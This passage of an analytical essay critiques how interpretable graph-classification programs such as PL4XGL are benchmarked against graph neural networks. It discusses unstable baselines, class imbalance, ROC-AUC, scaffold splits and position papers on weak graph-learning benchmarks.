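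This doesn't bias the gap in either direction, but it makes PL4XGL's leads look much more certain than they are. Cross-validation would fix this by dividing the data into ten parts, testing on each in turn, and averaging the results, so that every molecule is tested once. Based on the ProgNet paper's timings, this would take PL4XGL about 40 minutes for MUTAG and two days for Mutagenicity.

### Baselines that move

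PL4XGL, GDLNN and ProgNet share a lead author, Minseok Jeon, and test some of the same methods on the same datasets, so the accuracy percentages they report for those methods should be close.

| Method and dataset | PL4XGL paper (2024) | GDLNN paper (2025) | ProgNet paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN on MUTAG | 80.0 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| GAT on MUTAG | 89.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| GIN on MUTAG | 91.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
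| GAT on BACE | 52.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| PL4XGL on BACE | 80.9 | 82.8 | 82.2 |

GCN's scores on MUTAG range over 12 points. Jeon and colleagues got an even higher score, 90.0%, in the ProgNet paper when they retrained GCN with about as many parameters as ProgNet. PL4XGL's three scores on BACE differ by only two or three correctly classified molecules. Since PL4XGL is deterministic, the split or the settings must have changed.

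An unstable baseline can make the accuracy gap between programs and networks look too large or too small. Measuring against whichever network scored highest on the test set makes the gap look too large. If three equally good networks each have a standard error of two points, the highest score will be 1.7 points too high on average. With seven networks, it will be 2.7 points too high. The bias is smaller if the networks tend to get the same test items right by chance.

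A poorly tuned baseline makes the accuracy gap look too small. Jeon and Park searched a fair range of settings for their networks, but every network had three layers and used mean or maximum pooling, not sum pooling. Mean pooling discards the number of nodes in a graph, which matters on PROTEINS, where GraphChef's recipe works by counting nodes. Sum pooling might have raised the networks' scores and widened the gap between them and PL4XGL.

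### A constant answer on HIV

About 96.5% of the compounds in the HIV dataset are inactive, so the networks in the 2024 paper are hardly more accurate than a program that labels every compound inactive and never finds a drug candidate. GCN and GAT both scored 96.4% with no variation over five runs, as they would if they labelled every compound inactive. The best network, GraphSAGE, scored half a percentage point higher, a difference of about 20 molecules in a test set of 4,113.

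If PL4XGL had learned no programs and its catch-all had labelled every graph "inactive", its accuracy gap would still have been only about half a point. Class imbalance pushes accuracy gaps towards zero, however good or bad the models are.

GAT and GIN may also have always chosen the largest class on the web-page graphs, since they scored exactly 50.0% on Texas and 61.1% on Cornell in every run. These failures don't affect the gap between PL4XGL and the best network, but they lower the networks' average accuracy, which makes PL4XGL look better by comparison.

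### Ranking molecules, and splitting them by scaffold

Zheng and colleagues used ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for LLM4SD. This measure avoids the problem of imbalance because it depends only on how a model ranks active molecules against inactive ones. The curve plots the share of active molecules the model correctly labels active against the share of inactive ones it wrongly labels active, as the threshold for that label moves from strict to lenient.

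Suppose a model gives two active molecules scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three inactive ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one active and one inactive molecule, and the active one scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. A model that gives every molecule the same score ties every pair. Each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 50% however rare the active molecules are.

PL4XGL could produce such a ranking from its programs' quality scores, but the published results give only its accuracy. It would probably rank molecules less well than a network does, because it gives the same score to every molecule decided by the same program, whereas a network gives each molecule its own probability. Accuracy ignores this difference, so it may understate the gap between the two.

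The other change is in how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the links between them, without the side chains. Aspirin's scaffold is a benzene ring. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set, so the test molecules have scaffolds that are absent from the training data. A random split can put nearly identical molecules in both sets. The scaffold split is harder, but it is more realistic because chemists usually want predictions about new families of compounds.

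On BBBP, GIN's accuracy was between 83% and 87% on Jeon and colleagues' splits. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 66.7% for GIN on the scaffold split from the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a public collection of datasets with fixed splits. Accuracy and AUC measure different things, so the difference between these figures can't be read as a drop in performance of about 20 points. The OGB result is still much less flattering, because an AUC of 66.7% means that GIN ranked a third of the pairs of one positive and one negative molecule in the wrong order.

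Nobody has published results for PL4XGL on a scaffold split. Its bottom-up search starts from a complete description of one training molecule and may keep details shared only by very similar molecules. If so, random splits help PL4XGL more than they help the networks, and the accuracy gaps on BBBP and BACE are too favourable to it. But networks can also memorise families of molecules, so random splits may instead help them more.

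### Classifiers that ignore the edges

Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, retested five networks on nine datasets in more than 47,000 experiments. They first checked how the original papers had measured accuracy. Of the four papers that had tested their own network on graph classification, only one clearly reported accuracy on test data.

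Xu and colleagues reported GIN's accuracy on the same validation data they used to choose its settings. When researchers try many settings and keep the one that scores highest, part of that score is luck. GIN's score on Reddit threads is therefore probably too high, which makes GraphChef's trees look worse by comparison than they should. Jeon and Park chose their settings on validation data and tested on separate data, so their scores don't have this problem.

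Errica and colleagues also added two simple classifiers that don't use the edges. One, used for most of the chemical datasets, including PROTEINS and NCI1, counts the nodes of each type and feeds the counts to a small neural network. The other, used for ENZYMES and the social networks, transforms each node's features separately, adds up the results and classifies the total. Errica and colleagues were surprised that these classifiers did better than the GNNs on some datasets.

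Errica and colleagues see two possible explanations. Either the task doesn't depend on how the nodes are connected, or it does and the networks fail to use those connections. The second is hard to rule out, because the failure could come from the amount of data, the architecture or the settings.

Jeon and Park's pooled perceptron, which also ignores edges, came within about a point of the best network on six of their nine datasets. One of the six is BA-2Motifs, whose labels depend entirely on a planted shape. Each node's feature in that dataset is its number of links, and the two shapes have different numbers of links, so a classifier can tell them apart from the node features alone.

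A dataset of this kind can still give a correct accuracy gap for its own task, but that gap is weak evidence about tasks where structure matters. PL4XGL's programs are patterns of connected nodes. BACE may require neither such patterns nor message passing, so a tie there doesn't show that the patterns can replace message passing.

### The case against the benchmarks

Bechler-Speicher, who also led the work on TREE-G, and 11 co-authors predict in their paper's title that graph learning "will lose relevance due to poor benchmarks". They say MUTAG is too small for reliable comparisons and object to the heavy use of flat molecular graphs, which leave out a molecule's three-dimensional shape.

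Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use ENZYMES as their main example of unreliable results. A 2011 method that compares graphs by their local patterns reached about 52% accuracy. Early GNNs often passed 60%, but some papers from 2023 and 2024 report less than 30% for similar networks. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues blame inconsistent data splits and poor settings, such as training for only 100 passes over the data.

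PL4XGL scored 50.0% on ENZYMES, where it trailed the baseline network by more than on any other dataset. It would have led a network that scored 30% by 20 points, so the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Jeon and Park's baseline is at the high end of the published range, which makes the comparison at least a fair one.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also tested whether chemical bonds help networks classify molecules. They trained three networks on the real bonds and, separately, on a highly regular set of links unrelated to chemistry. They also trained one of the three, GraphConv, with no links. The table shows the AUC in percent.

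| Network | Edges | HIV | BBBP | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphConv | Real | 68.2 | 64.1 | 63.2 |
| GraphConv | Artificial | 67.9 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| GraphConv | None | 63.8 | 64.9 | 51.8 |
| GIN | Real | 69.7 | 66.7 | 53.4 |
| GIN | Artificial | 68.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| GAT | Real | 67.2 | 66.6 | 53.2 |
| GAT | Artificial | 67.8 | 60.3 | 62.8 |

By their count, the artificial links matched or beat the real bonds in five of the nine comparisons, all five on HIV and BACE. On BBBP, the real bonds were better for all three networks, though GraphConv did slightly better with no edges than with the real bonds.

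This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Each score averages only three runs, and one of the BACE scores has a standard deviation of 12 points. The atoms' features include their number of bonds, so even a network without edges receives some information about structure. The networks also performed poorly. GIN's 53.4% on BACE is barely better than chance, while Chen and colleagues got 73.3% from GIN in the MolEvolve experiments, possibly on a different split. On HIV, Miao and colleagues' GIN reached 76.7%. A badly trained network may fail to use information about bonds that a better one would use, so the position paper's criticism of weak baselines also applies to its own experiment.

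The test of tuning is more convincing. It used PCQM4Mv2, a large dataset of small molecules, where the task is to predict a quantum property of each molecule. Papers on graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other, usually use a 2021 result for a version of GIN as their baseline. That baseline's error was 0.1195, while the transformers' errors are between 0.083 and 0.091. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues enlarged and retuned the older network, its error fell to 0.0913, so most of the transformers' apparent advantage had come from an outdated baseline.

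The paper's section on alternative views doesn't defend the benchmarks. It points to the success of geometric deep learning, a neighbouring field that works with molecules in three dimensions and has contributed to protein design and materials science. The paper credits that success to meaningful benchmarks and real applications, so the example supports the paper's own argument.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) measured how common these problems are. A language model extracted 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, and Ritzert compared each with the best published result for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly better score in an earlier paper. The same was true of 16.8% of individual results. In 38.5% of the cases where a better score existed, using it closed at least half of the gap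 to the best known method.

The highest score reported across many papers is partly luck, so some of these "understated" baselines may have been accurate. Ritzert also matched methods by name, which can mix different versions of a network, and didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. Even so, weak baselines clearly make new methods look better, and they make a readable model's accuracy gap look smaller than it is.

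Ritzert's results also cast doubt on Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, three of the datasets in the PL4XGL paper. In 57.3% of the papers that use Cornell, every other kind of method reported is less accurate than the best perceptron known, which sees only the words on each page. A perceptron would therefore have been a harder test for PL4XGL than GCN and GIN, whose predictions the links make worse. Use of these datasets is still growing, while use of the older collection that includes MUTAG and ENZYMES is declining.

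### Stronger black boxes

The PL4XGL, GDLNN and ProgNet papers compare readable programs mostly with networks introduced between 2016 and 2018. They leave out graph transformers, networks pretrained on millions of molecules, and random forests trained on chemical fingerprints. Adding these models could raise the best black-box score but not lower it, so the reported accuracy gap between readable programs and black-box models may be too small.

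How much transformers would add is uncertain. Message-passing networks rank first on 47.2% of the datasets in Ritzert's collection, and transformers on 39.1%. Transformers lead slightly on whole-graph tasks, 49.6% to 43.0%. Ritzert also finds that traditional methods such as random forests and boosting remain strong on several datasets, especially molecular ones. This fits Zheng and colleagues' result for BACE.

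The HIV dataset has a fixed scaffold split and a public leaderboard, which makes comparison easier. The top entry on OGB's leaderboard, from March 2026, combines random forests with several GNNs, has 993 million parameters and reaches an AUC of 84.76%. A 2024 entry with 5.9 million parameters scores 0.01 points lower. The test set has only about 140 active compounds, so the standard error of the AUC is around two points and the order of the top entries means little. The leaders' advantage over an ordinary GIN is about eight points, much larger than the standard error.

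No GDL-based classifier has a published score on HIV. The closest thing to a readable competitor is MolEvolve, which beat Chen and colleagues' GIN by 2.3 points. If their split matches the leaderboard's, MolEvolve is also eight points behind the leaders, so the accuracy gap on HIV depends on which black box MolEvolve is compared with.

Even this rough comparison isn't possible for BBBP and BACE, because the published scores for GDL programs are accuracies on random splits, while results for stronger models are usually AUCs on scaffold splits. Running PL4XGL and GDLNN on OGB's versions of the two datasets would give comparable scores. Based on the ProgNet paper's timings, the mining itself would take less than half an hour.
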